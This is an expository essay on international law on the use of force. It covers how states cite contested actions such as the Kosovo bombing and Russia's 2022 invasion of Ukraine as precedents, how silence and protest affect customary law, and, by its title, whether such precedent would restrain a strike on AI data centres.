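# Precedent and Reciprocity: How States Cite Each Other's Contested Uses of Force, and Whether It Would Restrain a Strike on AI Data Centres

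## The ban on force and what "precedent" means between states

Since 1945 international law has forbidden states to use force against each other except in a few circumstances. Governments often disagree about whether a particular war, air strike or raid falls within these exceptions. A contested use of force is military action whose legality a substantial number of states dispute. Other governments may cite it later when they want to do something similar, and diplomats and lawyers call an act cited in this way a precedent. They also warn against setting a precedent when arguing that a government should not strike, for example, a rival's nuclear plant or the data centres where a rival trains its most advanced AI systems.

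When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia, Secretary of State Rice called Kosovo "a special case" that could not be a precedent for any other situation (*U.S. Recognizes Kosovo as Independent State*, 2008). In March 2014, with Russia in effective control of the Ukrainian peninsula of Crimea, the Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said after talks in London that "if Kosovo was a special case, Crimea is as much special as Kosovo" (translated in The Moscow Times, *Lavrov and Kerry Fail to Reach Agreement on Ukraine*, 2014). In that sentence Lavrov claimed for Russia the same latitude that the West had claimed for itself, rather than arguing that Kosovo had changed the law.

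### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires members to refrain "in their international relations from the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Some governments and lawyers used to argue that this wording did not cover force with no aggressive aim, such as a rescue of endangered citizens or an intervention to stop atrocities. Others held that the ban had lapsed during the Cold War because it depended on a working Security Council, which vetoes had paralysed. The legal scholar Claus Kress, in *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law*, judges that both arguments are now largely a thing of the past. A state that uses force on foreign soil needs a recognised justification, whatever its motive.

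The choice of weapon makes little difference either. According to Kress, the prevailing view is that force is defined by its effects, so a cyber operation that threatens lives or property in another country can count. His example is Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iranian nuclear facilities, which unconfirmed reports attribute to the United States and Israel. The ban does not cover a government policing its own territory, because that government is not acting in its international relations. A government may also, in principle, consent to foreign forces fighting on its soil.

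Apart from consent, the ban on force has two accepted exceptions. One is authorisation by the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39), it may take military action (Article 42). The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal for this. No member has ever done so, as Kress notes, and since Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 the Council has instead authorised willing states to use force.

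The voting rules limit this exception. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement action over its own war. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, can condemn the war, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

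The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. "Collective" means that a state may also help to defend another at its request. Not every use of force is grave enough to be an armed attack, and the threshold is unsettled. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest forms of force. In 2003, in a case about oil platforms, it did not rule out that an attack on a single warship might be enough.

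Other parts of the exception are just as unsettled. Kress describes unresolved disputes over whether a state may act before an imminent attack lands, whether a non-state armed group can commit an armed attack, and whether violence against a state's citizens abroad ever amounts to one. These disputes matter because self-defence is almost the only argument left to a state that acts without the Security Council's authorisation or the consent of the state concerned. Before 1945, governments quite often justified force as necessity or reprisal. Kress finds no noteworthy tendency to do so today, and observes that states take more trouble than they did in the Charter's first decades to connect their action to an armed attack.

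Article 51 also requires a state that acts in self-defence to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. Governments often use this letter to state publicly for the first time what they think the law allows them to do. Other states can then reject that position, accept it or quote it back later. The letters vary a lot in quality, and Kress complains that Turkey's letter about its 2018 operation in Kurdish-held parts of Syria contained little beyond laconic assertions of fact.

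### Law that states make by acting

The Charter does not define "armed attack", and amending it to add a definition would be very hard. In practice, governments work out the meaning by acting, explaining their actions and responding to each other. Part of this is treaty interpretation, which is how Kress mainly sees the dispute over armed groups. The rest belongs to customary law, the unwritten international law that states form through what they do and what they accept as law.

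The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how to identify it in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The test asks what states actually do and, separately, whether they do it in the belief that the law requires, permits or forbids it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*. Neither the practice nor the belief is enough on its own to establish custom. The Commission's example of a failed claim is a case about diplomatic asylum, in which the Court found states' conduct so contradictory and so influenced by political expediency that it could not identify a rule.

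This means that bombing raids, even repeated ones, do not make law unless states treat them as lawful. The Commission looks for acceptance among the states that could react to an act as well as those that carried it out, so an attacker cannot change the law alone. Bans create a further difficulty because most of the practice that supports them consists of states not doing something, and states do not report to the Security Council that they have refrained from using force.

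A violation need not weaken the rule. Ruys, Corten and Hofer (2018), in *The Jus Contra Bellum and the Power of Precedent*, cite a passage from the Nicaragua judgment on this point ("jus contra bellum" is a Latin name for the law on the use of force). According to that passage, a state that appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is valid. Not every scholar accepts this. Those who give more weight to what states do than to what they say can see the same event as weakening the rule.

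### Precedent without judges

In an English or American court, a precedent is an earlier decision that lower courts must follow. The Peace Palace Library in The Hague notes that this doctrine, *stare decisis*, does not apply to the International Court of Justice, because under Article 59 of its Statute a judgment binds only the parties and only in that case. The International Law Commission's draft conclusion in the United Nations' *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2024) is that international courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues, but that those decisions are not binding unless a specific instrument or rule makes them so. Raxter reports in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that the Commission provisionally adopted the conclusion on first reading in May 2025. Past judgments still carry weight, and the International Court of Justice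 routinely refers to its own.

Most uses of force never produce a judgment, because the Court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. They can consent by referring the case jointly, by signing a treaty that sends such disputes to the Court, or by each filing a declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The Court did not discuss self-defence in any detail until 1986, four decades after the Charter. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto any action there.

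When governments argue about precedents for using force, they usually mean events. Ruys and his co-editors use the word in this sense, for state practice together with other states' reactions to it. Their introduction opens a volume of sixty-five case studies, from an 1837 British raid on an American steamboat to the 2017 West African intervention in the Gambia. Some of these operations drew hardly any international reaction or legal scrutiny. The editors see value in arguing from such cases because it pushes states towards consistency and clarifies vague rules. But they warn that states and scholars read the same incident in completely different ways, and sometimes credit the intervening state with arguments it never made. Without a court to correct them, such misreadings can circulate for decades. The editors also warn that both states and scholars rely heavily on operations by a few Western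 countries, above all the United States.

### Four things the word runs together

"This will set a precedent" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about contested uses of force goes wrong because people switch between these meanings. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them.

Suppose Averna bombs a chemical plant in Borland, a rival with which it is at peace. Borland was not preparing an attack. Averna reports the raid to the Security Council as self-defence and argues that a state may destroy a factory that could arm its enemy years from now. Many governments object.

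The raid becomes a **legal precedent** if other states come to accept the claim behind it, so that it helps to change or clarify the law. Suppose that over the next decade most governments accept Averna's reading of Article 51, even Borland, because it is worried about factories in a third country. The right of self-defence would then be wider than it was, though Borland might never bomb anyone or need the raid as an excuse.

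**Rhetorical precedent.** Suppose instead that nobody accepts Averna's claim. Fifteen years later Borland invades a small neighbour, following a plan that its general staff drew up before the raid and would have carried out anyway. When Averna protests, Borland's ambassador brings up the raid on the chemical plant. The raid is now a rhetorical precedent, a past act cited to excuse a new one, whether or not the law has changed. Citing it may still help Borland by embarrassing a critic or giving undecided governments a reason to stay out, but the raid played no part in the decision to invade. There was a hint of this in Lavrov's remarks in London. TASS's *Western sanctions against Russia are a counterproductive instrument* reports that he mentioned in passing that precedents in international law existed, then went straight on to what Crimea meant for Russia.

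**Imitation.** In another version, Borland's leaders see that Averna destroyed its target and suffered almost no consequences. They conclude that such raids carry little risk, and they bomb a similar plant in the small neighbour, which they would otherwise have left alone. This is imitation, meaning force that a state would not have used without another state's earlier example. Borland might well not mention Averna's raid, since citing it would come close to approving an attack on its own soil. It cites a border skirmish as its justification instead, and other states reject that too. The first raid has led to a second, even though no state has cited it and the law has not changed.

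**Retaliation.** Suppose that Borland fires missiles at Averna's airbases on the night of the raid. It needs no precedent for this, because it would have hit back even if its leaders knew of no earlier case of one state bombing another's factory. If Averna's attack is still under way, Article 51 may cover the response. Kress sets out the prevailing view that self-defence lasts only until the attack has been halted and repelled, so missiles fired a month later would be much harder to justify.

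Retaliation and imitation are the easiest to confuse, because neither would have happened without Averna's raid. Borland retaliates because the raid injured it, and it strikes Averna. A state that imitates the raid acts on something it learned from it, and it could be any state, attacking anyone.

Real cases will often mix retaliation, rhetorical precedent and imitation. Borland might wait a month, bomb a chemical plant in Averna, and defend itself by reading Averna's own letter to the Security Council aloud. Borland would be retaliating and using the letter as a rhetorical precedent. It would also be imitating Averna if it chose that sort of target only because Averna had done so first, but an outsider probably could not tell. Any exchange of strikes on data centres would be ambiguous in the same way.

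The evidence for each also differs. Legal change shows up in what other governments accept, and excuses in speeches and letters, so both leave a public record. Imitation mostly does not. Establishing it requires knowing what a state would have done without the example, which takes internal documents or a comparison across many cases. Whether states cite an example, and how often, is therefore weak evidence of whether they copied it.

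Any contested use of force, then, raises four questions: whether it changes the law, whether it gives others an excuse, whether it causes further force beyond the victim's own response, and whether the prospect of any of this restrains a government before it strikes. Answering the first three does not settle the fourth, because restraint depends on what leaders expect. A cabinet might hold back for fear of imitators who would never have appeared, or go ahead because it underestimates a real danger. It might also hold back because it fears the victim's missiles, and say afterwards that it was worried about the precedent.

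## How other states' reactions decide whether the law changes

Averna's raid on Borland's chemical plant would widen the right of self-defence only if other governments came to share Averna's reading of that right. After a state uses force and explains why it thinks the law allowed it, other states accept the claim, protest or keep quiet. Over the years, and usually after more incidents of the same kind, their responses may add up to agreement.

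The case studies that Ruys and colleagues collected follow almost the same order. Each author had to set out the facts and politics, the parties' legal arguments and the reactions of other states before assessing whether the operation was lawful and what it meant for the law. The editors insisted on this order because articles about a single incident tend to reflect their author's own verdict on it. They also think that precedent has a real influence on states. Governments cite earlier incidents in Security Council debates, and the editors see such arguments as helping to draw states towards obeying the rules. For example, a government that condemned another state's air strike has to explain how its own strike differs if it wants others to tolerate it.

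### The reasoning in Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice set out the standard account of this process in 1986. The United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It justified this legally as collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was attacking El Salvador.

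The judges had to explain how a ban that states sometimes break could be customary law. In paragraph 186 they said it was enough that states generally followed the rule and generally treated departures from it as breaches, rather than as signs of a new rule. They added, in the passage that Ruys and colleagues cite, that a state claiming an exception confirms the rule even if the claim fails. For example, a government that says it bombed in self-defence accepts that the bombing would have been unlawful without an attack to respond to.

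Several states had recently intervened abroad on the side of rebels, and the Court asked whether this had created a general right to support an opposition whose cause seemed worthy. It applied the usual test of practice and *opinio juris*. A state's reliance on a new right or exception might start to change custom, the Court said in paragraph 207, but only "if shared in principle by other States".

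The Court found that nobody had claimed such a right. American officials had given reasons for intervening, such as a country's ideology or the level of its armaments, but the judges classed these as statements of policy. Nicaragua had expressed sympathy for opposition movements abroad without calling that a legal basis for intervention. The Court said it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they did not advance themselves. On that reasoning, a state that strikes without giving a legal basis offers other states no legal claim to accept.

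Paragraph 207 concerns the rule against coercive interference in another state's affairs, not the ban on force. But lawyers apply the same reasoning to both rules, and the Court held that an intervention involving force breaches both.

Whether a claim is new depends on how closely one describes it. Averna calls its raid self-defence, which is an exception in the Charter, and described that way the raid confirms the ban on force. More exactly, Averna claims a right to destroy a factory years before any attack, which makes the raid an attempt to change the law. The exact description is more useful because it lets other governments see what they would be agreeing to.

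### Approval for one operation only

On this account, a single operation affects the law only through the general claim used to justify it. Hakimi (2018), in *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, argues that this overlooks how states sometimes support an operation that no recognised exception covers, while making clear that they are judging only that case.

Hakimi's example is the American strike on a Syrian airfield in April 2017, after evidence emerged that the Syrian government had again used chemical weapons. Syria had not consented, the Security Council had not authorised the strike, and the United States was not defending itself. Washington cited the facts of the particular case and did not propose a new exception to the ban on force. Other governments overwhelmingly supported the strike for similarly case-specific reasons. Most legal commentators called it unlawful, while some, including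 the former State Department lawyer Harold Koh, argued that the law had or was developing a right of humanitarian intervention. Hakimi thinks both camps misread the event, because states treated the strike as if it were lawful but signalled that they might respond differently to a later one.

Hakimi calls this "informal regulation", and it works through the Security Council. The Council can condone an operation without authorising it, for example in a press release or a presidential statement. This makes the operation easier to defend in law and harder to challenge, without changing the general rule. Hakimi compares this to jury nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant who is guilty under the law, and the acquittal is legally effective but does not change the law for later defendants.

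This account describes the reaction to the Syrian strike better than either rival reading, but approval of this kind may not stay confined to its case. Many of the lawyers Hakimi responds to fear a slippery slope, and one of them, Anthea Roberts, warned that other great powers would conclude that they could disregard the law too. The American law professor Jack Goldsmith holds that later use determines an act's value as a precedent, whatever its supporters intended. States could therefore approve an operation purely on its facts, leaving the law unchanged, and still give another state an excuse to use force. The Security Council also issues presidential statements only by consensus, so a rival of the attacking state can block this kind of approval if it has a seat there.

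### When silence counts as acceptance

Most governments say nothing in public about most uses of force. If all that silence counted as acceptance, the law could change a great deal without anyone deciding to change it. Lawyers call silence that does count as acceptance "acquiescence".

*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a study for Harvard Law School, examines how much legal significance silence can have. It defines silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response to an act or statement that reflects a legal position. The study catalogues more than 400 communications that states made to the Security Council when claiming self-defence, from 24 October 1945 to the end of 2018.

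*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), the researchers' summary of their study, also lists incidents in which scholars gave legal significance to a lack of response. Among them are Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe in Uganda, Colombia's 2008 attack on a guerrilla camp in Ecuador, and the campaign against Islamic State in Syria that began in 2014. Those scholars were usually arguing for a wider right to use force.

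The catalogue records claims but cannot show why other governments left them unanswered. Some governments may never have seen the claims, because the UN apparently does not alert all its members when it receives a self-defence letter. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no amount of silence has clear legal force by itself. According to the abstract of *Quantum of Silence*, there is arguably a strong but rebuttable presumption that silence alone does not amount to acceptance, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on silence.

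Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, an address to the Council of Europe's committee of government legal advisers, uses the decisions of international courts to identify when a state's silence counts as acceptance of another state's claim. The claim must be definite, consistently held, and affect the rights of the silent state. The silent state must know about the claim, or be in a position where it should, and must have had a reasonable time to respond, with nothing impairing its ability to do so. These conditions interact, so a clear claim that many states repeat needs less time than a vague one. Courts have rarely accepted excuses for silence such as good neighbourliness or economic pressure. But most of their decisions concern territorial disputes between two states, on facts from the nineteenth or early twentieth century.

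The victim should clearly speak up, but with the use of force it is much harder to say who else should. Azaria rejects a general rule that every UN member is expected to object whenever a state tries to loosen the ban, even though they all have a legal interest in it. That would make the rules that protect everyone easier to erode, because an attacker would only need enough foreign ministries to overlook its letter. She instead expects a reaction from states with a closer connection, such as those in the same region, those on the Security Council or those that joined its debate on the matter. Government lawyers who answered her research project's anonymous questionnaire disagreed on whether third states are expected to react, and some said they did not know. Nobody from the Asian and Pacific group answered.

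Timing raises a similar problem. Members of the Security Council can read a self-defence letter as soon as it appears in the UN's online system. Azaria would presume that all other states know of the letter only once the UN Secretariat has published it in the *Repertoire*, the systematic record of the Council's practice.

In *State Silence and the Law on the Use of Force* (2025), the chapter her address draws on, Azaria notes that debate at the UN spreads knowledge of states' claims, which can make silence look more like acceptance. But silence is harder to treat as acceptance here because the ban on force is *jus cogens*, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, and the new claims all seek wider exceptions to it. In her address, Azaria says that changing such a rule takes weighty evidence, such as a General Assembly debate in which a broad and representative group of states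 consistently makes the same clear claim. If attackers contradict themselves or each other, nobody can tell what a silent state has accepted, and the law stays as it is.

### Russia's claims of February and March 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it put its legal claims in writing, and nearly every government had a chance to respond. Corten and Koutroulis (2023) examined the claims and responses in *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*, using much the same method as the volume of case studies Corten had co-edited. They rejected some lawyers' view that Russia's arguments were too absurd to analyse as law, because lawyers would have trouble agreeing on what counts as absurd.

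On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Russia sent the Security Council a letter under Article 51 with a speech by President Putin attached. The speech covered decades of international politics and alleged a genocide in the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where separatists had proclaimed republics in Donetsk and Luhansk. Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, arguing that the treaty gave Russia no right to use force. In a letter to the Court on 7 March, Russia replied that it had never relied on the Convention, that its legal basis was self-defence, and that the genocide was part of the background. This reply served Russia's interests, because the Court would have had no jurisdiction without a dispute about the Convention, but it also committed Russia to a single legal argument. In a provisional order on 16 March, the Court doubted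 that the Convention allows a state to use force unilaterally on another's territory to stop a genocide.

Russia recognised the two republics as states on 21 February. They asked it for military help against Ukraine, and Russia claimed to be acting in collective self-defence. In form, this followed the Nicaragua judgment, which requires the victim of an attack to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for assistance. The argument depended on the recognition, because if Donetsk is part of Ukraine, fighting between its separatists and the Ukrainian army is a civil war. Russia could call the same shelling an armed attack by one country on another only if Donetsk was a state.

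Corten and Koutroulis treat this as a new reading of an old exception and find several faults in it. Whatever power the republics had came from Russian support, so they lacked the independence that statehood requires. Other states had also condemned earlier interventions, such as the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, on behalf of authorities that the intervening state had recognised unilaterally.

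The chronology does not work either. Russia appeared to rely on the theory of remedial secession, under which a people may break away from a state that abuses it badly enough. The abuses must come before the new state exists, because they entitle it to exist, but they can be an armed attack on that state only if they happen after it exists.

Some passages of the speech also suggested that Russia was defending itself against a future threat. Corten and Koutroulis could not establish whether Russia meant this as a legal argument or a political one.

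Eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted on 25 February to condemn the invasion, and Russia vetoed the resolution. On 2 March the General Assembly deplored it as aggression in violation of Article 2(4), by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. A vote does not reveal what a government thinks of a legal argument, so Corten and Koutroulis read the speeches as well and sorted them into four groups:

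- Most states said in plain legal terms that the invasion was unlawful. Bolivia did so even though it abstained.
- Others implied it. Bangladesh, which also abstained, insisted that states must obey the Charter's rules on force without exception.
- China, India and several more avoided the question of legality and spoke in general terms about sovereignty and territorial integrity.
- Syria alone endorsed Russia's legal case.

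Even governments that voted with Russia declined to repeat its argument. North Korea spoke of legitimate security concerns, and Eritrea complained about sanctions.

How governments object also matters. When they criticise a doubtful claim of self-defence, they often say only that the response was unnecessary or disproportionate, which can imply that there was something to defend against. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they rejected that premise. Many had already done so on 23 February, the day before the invasion, by refusing to treat the Donetsk and Luhansk republics as states. Corten and Koutroulis conclude that the episode confirmed the established law.

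Of the 35 abstaining states, 21 never spoke in the debate, and the article counts them among those that gave Russia's argument no support. Under Azaria's conditions, that may slightly understate Russia's support, because every government knew about the invasion and the Assembly was holding the kind of universal debate in which she thinks silence could count as acceptance. But Russia never made clear when the supposed attack on the republics began or which acts it consisted of, so it is hard to say what a silent state would have been accepting. Even if all 21 had agreed with Russia, they would have been far too few to change a rule of *jus cogens*.

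### Whether protest is enough

Russia kept fighting. In September 2022 it annexed four Ukrainian regions, and the next month the General Assembly condemned the annexation by 143 votes to 5. A permanent member of the Security Council can break the ban on force on this scale and veto the Council's response, so it may seem odd to call the rule confirmed. Corten and Koutroulis acknowledge the realist view that the ban exists only on paper, though their own approach is different.

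Under the Nicaragua reasoning, no breach can count against the rule by itself, however large it is and whether or not the state pleads an exception. A theory that treats violations as support for a rule deserves some suspicion. But this theory can fail a test, because it depends on how other governments respond. If they had reacted to the invasion with indifference or adopted Russia's argument, that would have been evidence of a change in the law, but they did neither.

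But words alone are not enough, because custom also rests on practice. A few powerful states that keep using force do not undo a general practice among more than 190 states. If many states used force routinely and others stopped protesting, the rule could lapse, which lawyers call desuetude. Azaria told the legal advisers in March 2026 that she saw no evidence that the law was close to that stage, though she thought the risk was always there. She also described a more gradual danger, in which unanswered claims leave room for other states to assert the same exception openly and often, until the circumstances do call for a reaction and silence begins to count as acceptance.

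Most states can therefore keep a new exception out of the law by rejecting it, as long as they continue to object and mostly obey the rule themselves, but their rejection does not stop a state that is already fighting.

Governments may also tire of objecting, which takes time and sometimes loses them goodwill. When the General Assembly voted in November 2022 on holding Russia to account and recording the damage for reparations, support fell to 94, with 14 against and 73 abstentions. This vote was about the consequences of the invasion, so it does not show that dozens of governments had come to think the invasion lawful. Corten and Koutroulis suspect that resentment of double standards explains part of the drop. When Bolivia condemned the invasion, it put Ukraine at the end of a list that included Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. Corten and Koutroulis argue that the charge of double standards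 would lose some of its force if Russia's critics applied the rules consistently. They also warn governments against assuming that an intervention can be one of a kind, since the arguments made for it may "come back to haunt them".

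## "Not a precedent": how NATO states tried to contain Kosovo

A government that wants to use force without giving others an excuse to do the same may say that its case is unique. Lawyers call this a *sui generis* ("of its own kind") claim. Most NATO members made this claim in 1999, when they bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. They listed the circumstances that made the case unusual, did not claim a general right to intervene, and went back to the Security Council after the bombing.

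Nine years later the United States again called Kosovo a special case, this time when recognising its independence. The bombing concerns when a state may use force, and the recognition concerns when a territory may become a state, but people often conflate the two as "the Kosovo precedent".

### The air campaign of 1999

During 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces fought an Albanian guerrilla group in Kosovo and attacked Albanian civilians. According to Steinke (2015), in *A Look Back at NATO’s 1999 Kosovo Campaign*, more than 1,500 Albanians were killed and over 400,000 driven from their homes over much of that year. The Security Council passed three resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement. The Council imposed an arms embargo, demanded a ceasefire and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe", but it did not authorise force, as Russia and China pointed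 out at the time. Peace talks failed in early 1999. NATO did not ask for authorisation because it expected Russia and China to veto it. It bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June.

Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, so self-defence was not available either. Goldsmith (2013), in *The Kosovo Precedent for Syria Isn’t Much of a Precedent*, quotes an account by Michael Matheson, a senior State Department lawyer, of how Washington handled this. Many NATO states, including the United States, did not accept humanitarian intervention as a legal basis for war. NATO therefore relied on what Matheson called "the unique combination of a number of factors":

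- Yugoslavia had not complied with the Security Council's Chapter VII demands.
- Kosovo was in danger of a humanitarian disaster.
- The Council could not reach a clear decision adequate to deal with that disaster.
- Serb actions seriously threatened peace and security in the region.

Matheson called this a "pragmatic justification", meant to avoid any doctrine that might trouble individual members or "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others". In *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law*, Wippman (2001) notes that the United States usually gives a specific legal rationale for significant military action.

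The list limits imitators by adding conditions. If NATO had claimed a right to stop humanitarian disasters, any government that could point to a disaster might have used it. A government relying on Matheson's list would also need a defied Council resolution, a deadlocked Council and a threat to the region. Deeks (2013), in *The Value of Kosovo as a Non-Legal Precedent*, describes the "factors" approach as intended to make it hard for other states to claim that their own cases matched so many distinct circumstances.

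But Matheson did not say whether all four factors were necessary, or which mattered most. Other officials gave different lists. On the eve of the bombing, a State Department spokesman included Yugoslavia's failure to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal, which is not among Matheson's four. A government that never says which conditions are essential avoids committing itself, but it also lets later governments decide how similar a new case must be to the original.

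NATO returned to the Security Council to show that it still accepted the Council's authority. On the day the bombing ended, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international military force there. Some lawyers read this as approval of the bombing after the fact. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos reject that reading in *The Kosovo Crisis*, their case study of the campaign in the volume edited by Ruys and colleagues, because the resolution neither condemned nor ratified the bombing, and the Council often has to deal with situations created illegally.

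### Allies who disagreed about the law

Waxman (2013), in *Intervention to Stop Atrocities*, compares what the United States and Britain said in the Security Council when the bombing began. The United States called the action "justified and necessary", while Britain called it "legally justifiable" on grounds of overwhelming humanitarian necessity. The next day the British defence secretary, George Robertson, told Parliament that the legal justification was an "accepted principle that force may be used in extreme circumstances" to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. He added that force had to be the only means of averting it. In 2000 Robertson, by then NATO's Secretary General, issued a report for the alliance that cited five factors as a sufficient legal basis but stated no such principle.

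The British claim is easier both to reuse and to reject than the American list, because it sets out a rule.

When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, Belgium argued both that the Security Council's resolutions supported the bombing and that the law allowed armed humanitarian intervention. It said there were plenty of precedents, including India's intervention in East Pakistan, Tanzania's in Uganda and Vietnam's in Cambodia. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos object that those states had not claimed a right of humanitarian intervention and had relied on some form of self-defence. Belgium was using these interventions to support a claim that the intervening states had not made, which is much what Matheson feared others would do with NATO's. In September 1999, Belgium told the General Assembly that Kosovo was exceptional and not a precedent.

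Germany was the most uneasy. In October 1998, five months before the bombing, its foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told the German parliament that "NATO's decision must not become a precedent". He worried that it would lead to further exceptions and weaken the UN Security Council's monopoly on authorising force. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, described Kosovo as an exceptional combination of circumstances.

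Other governments' reactions depended on what they were asked. On 26 March 1999 the Security Council rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian draft that would have condemned the bombing. Steinke treats this as a sign of fairly wide support for NATO. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos give the vote less weight because some members objected that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. They find that most governments and groups of states that responded criticised the bombing on legal grounds. That September the Group of 77, then made up of 132 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

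The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which examined the war afterwards, concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". On this view, NATO broke the law for good reasons, and the law should stay as it was. The American scholar Thomas Franck compared this to mitigating circumstances, which reduce the consequences of a breach without making it lawful. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos accept that the position is coherent but ask who decides what is legitimate, and by what criteria. Without agreed answers, any state can call its own breach legitimate.

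### The special case of 2008

Kosovo's leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008, after almost nine years of UN administration. Rice's "special case" disclaimer covered recognition rather than force, but recognition can help a state justify force, as Russia later tried to do by recognising Donetsk and Luhansk.

At Serbia's proposal, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The International Court of Justice (2010) took this to mean whether international law prohibited the declaration, and held by ten votes to four that it did not. *A Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo* (2019) lists the three sources of law the court applied: general international law, Resolution 1244 and the constitutional framework for Kosovo's provisional self-government.

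The judges did not decide whether Kosovo had become a state or whether other governments had validly recognised it. They also left open whether international law gives anyone a right to break away from an existing state. The Supreme Court of Canada had been asked that question about Quebec, but the General Assembly had not asked it about Kosovo. The judges noted that an act that breaks no rule is not necessarily the exercise of a right. They did not rule on the 1999 bombing either, and Yugoslavia's cases against the NATO members had already failed for lack of jurisdiction.

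The Court therefore neither accepted nor rejected the American claim that Kosovo was a special case. But according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010), state practice from the eighteenth to the early twentieth century clearly indicated that declaring independence was not banned. That part of the Court's reasoning does not depend on anything unusual about Kosovo, so it would cover many declarations elsewhere, although other governments would still have to decide whether to recognise the result.

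### American officials and Syria

In 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called Kosovo "a unique situation sui generis in the region of the Balkans". In August 2013 the United States was considering air strikes on Syria, whose government it suspected of using chemical weapons. Slate (2013), citing The New York Times, reported that President Obama's national security aides were studying the Kosovo air war as a possible blueprint.

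Goldsmith saw this as confirming his view that an act's value as a precedent depends on its later use and cannot be settled at the time. American officials tried in 1999 to keep Kosovo from becoming a legal precedent, but they could not bind their successors, let alone other countries.

Deeks explained that officials would want to cite a case their predecessors had called unique because doing so shows that they know their history and that earlier officials made a similar choice. She then compared Syria with Kosovo factor by factor. Syria had serious refugee flows, a risk of spreading instability, widespread violations of international law and probably a coalition willing to act. It had no proposed peace agreement like the one in Kosovo, and the coalition would not have come from the region. But there was evidence of chemical weapons in Syria, a factor absent in Kosovo. Her comparison shows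 that a list of factors is a weak barrier to comparison, since a missing factor need not rule it out and a new factor can make up for the missing one.

The United States did not strike Syria that year. After a later round of American air strikes there, Lawfare's *How Does the Syria Situation Stack Up to the “Factors” that Justified Intervention in Kosovo?* suggested that Washington again had reasons for intervening but no basis in the Charter.

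Goldsmith's argument seems clearly right about rhetorical precedent, because anyone can cite any earlier case. It needs qualifying when applied to legal precedent, because what NATO governments said in 1999 affects how much support a later government can claim for a right to intervene.

### One-sided exceptions

The American law professor Eric Posner, in *The Kosovo precedent*, bluntly paraphrases Matheson's account as "we broke the law; we won't do it again; and you better not, either". Posner says Washington did not propose a general right of humanitarian intervention because other countries could have used it too, and because it would have made the Security Council veto less valuable. But he argues that governments have a reason to accept the ban on force only if everyone else follows it. If the United States can set the ban aside for "pragmatic" reasons and nobody else can, in effect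 only the United States has a veto. Posner thinks Russia and China reasonably concluded that Kosovo was not a single exception, given the American invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, and arguably the 2011 intervention in Libya.

Posner overstates when he says that nobody believes the Kosovo intervention was legal, since Britain and Belgium both argued that it was. Libya is also a weak example, as his "arguably" may concede, because the Security Council had authorised force there. His central argument does not depend on either point. A state can ask others to tolerate one breach, but the request becomes less believable with each further breach. Posner does not show that this is why Russia later used force, because he offers no evidence about how its leaders made their decisions.

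Two other American law professors, Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, went further during the Syria debate, arguing that a law ceases to be law when a country as powerful as the United States repeatedly breaks it. Goldsmith replied that if so, the Charter's law on force had ended long before. He also doubted, in *More on The Impact of Kosovo + Syria* (Goldsmith 2013), that citing Kosovo over Syria would lead to many new interventions, because he thought states decide whether to intervene based on their national interests, with little influence from legal norms.

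### What the disclaimer can protect

The best argument for saying "not a precedent" concerns *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits an act. In 1999 NATO's members supplied plenty of state practice, but most would not claim a legal right to intervene. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos think that Germany and France, by insisting that Kosovo was exceptional, may even have denied that they were claiming to act legally. Lawyers who want to prove a right of humanitarian intervention therefore cannot count all nineteen NATO members as accepting it, though some have tried. Only Britain and Belgium clearly argued for such a right, and the Netherlands came close.

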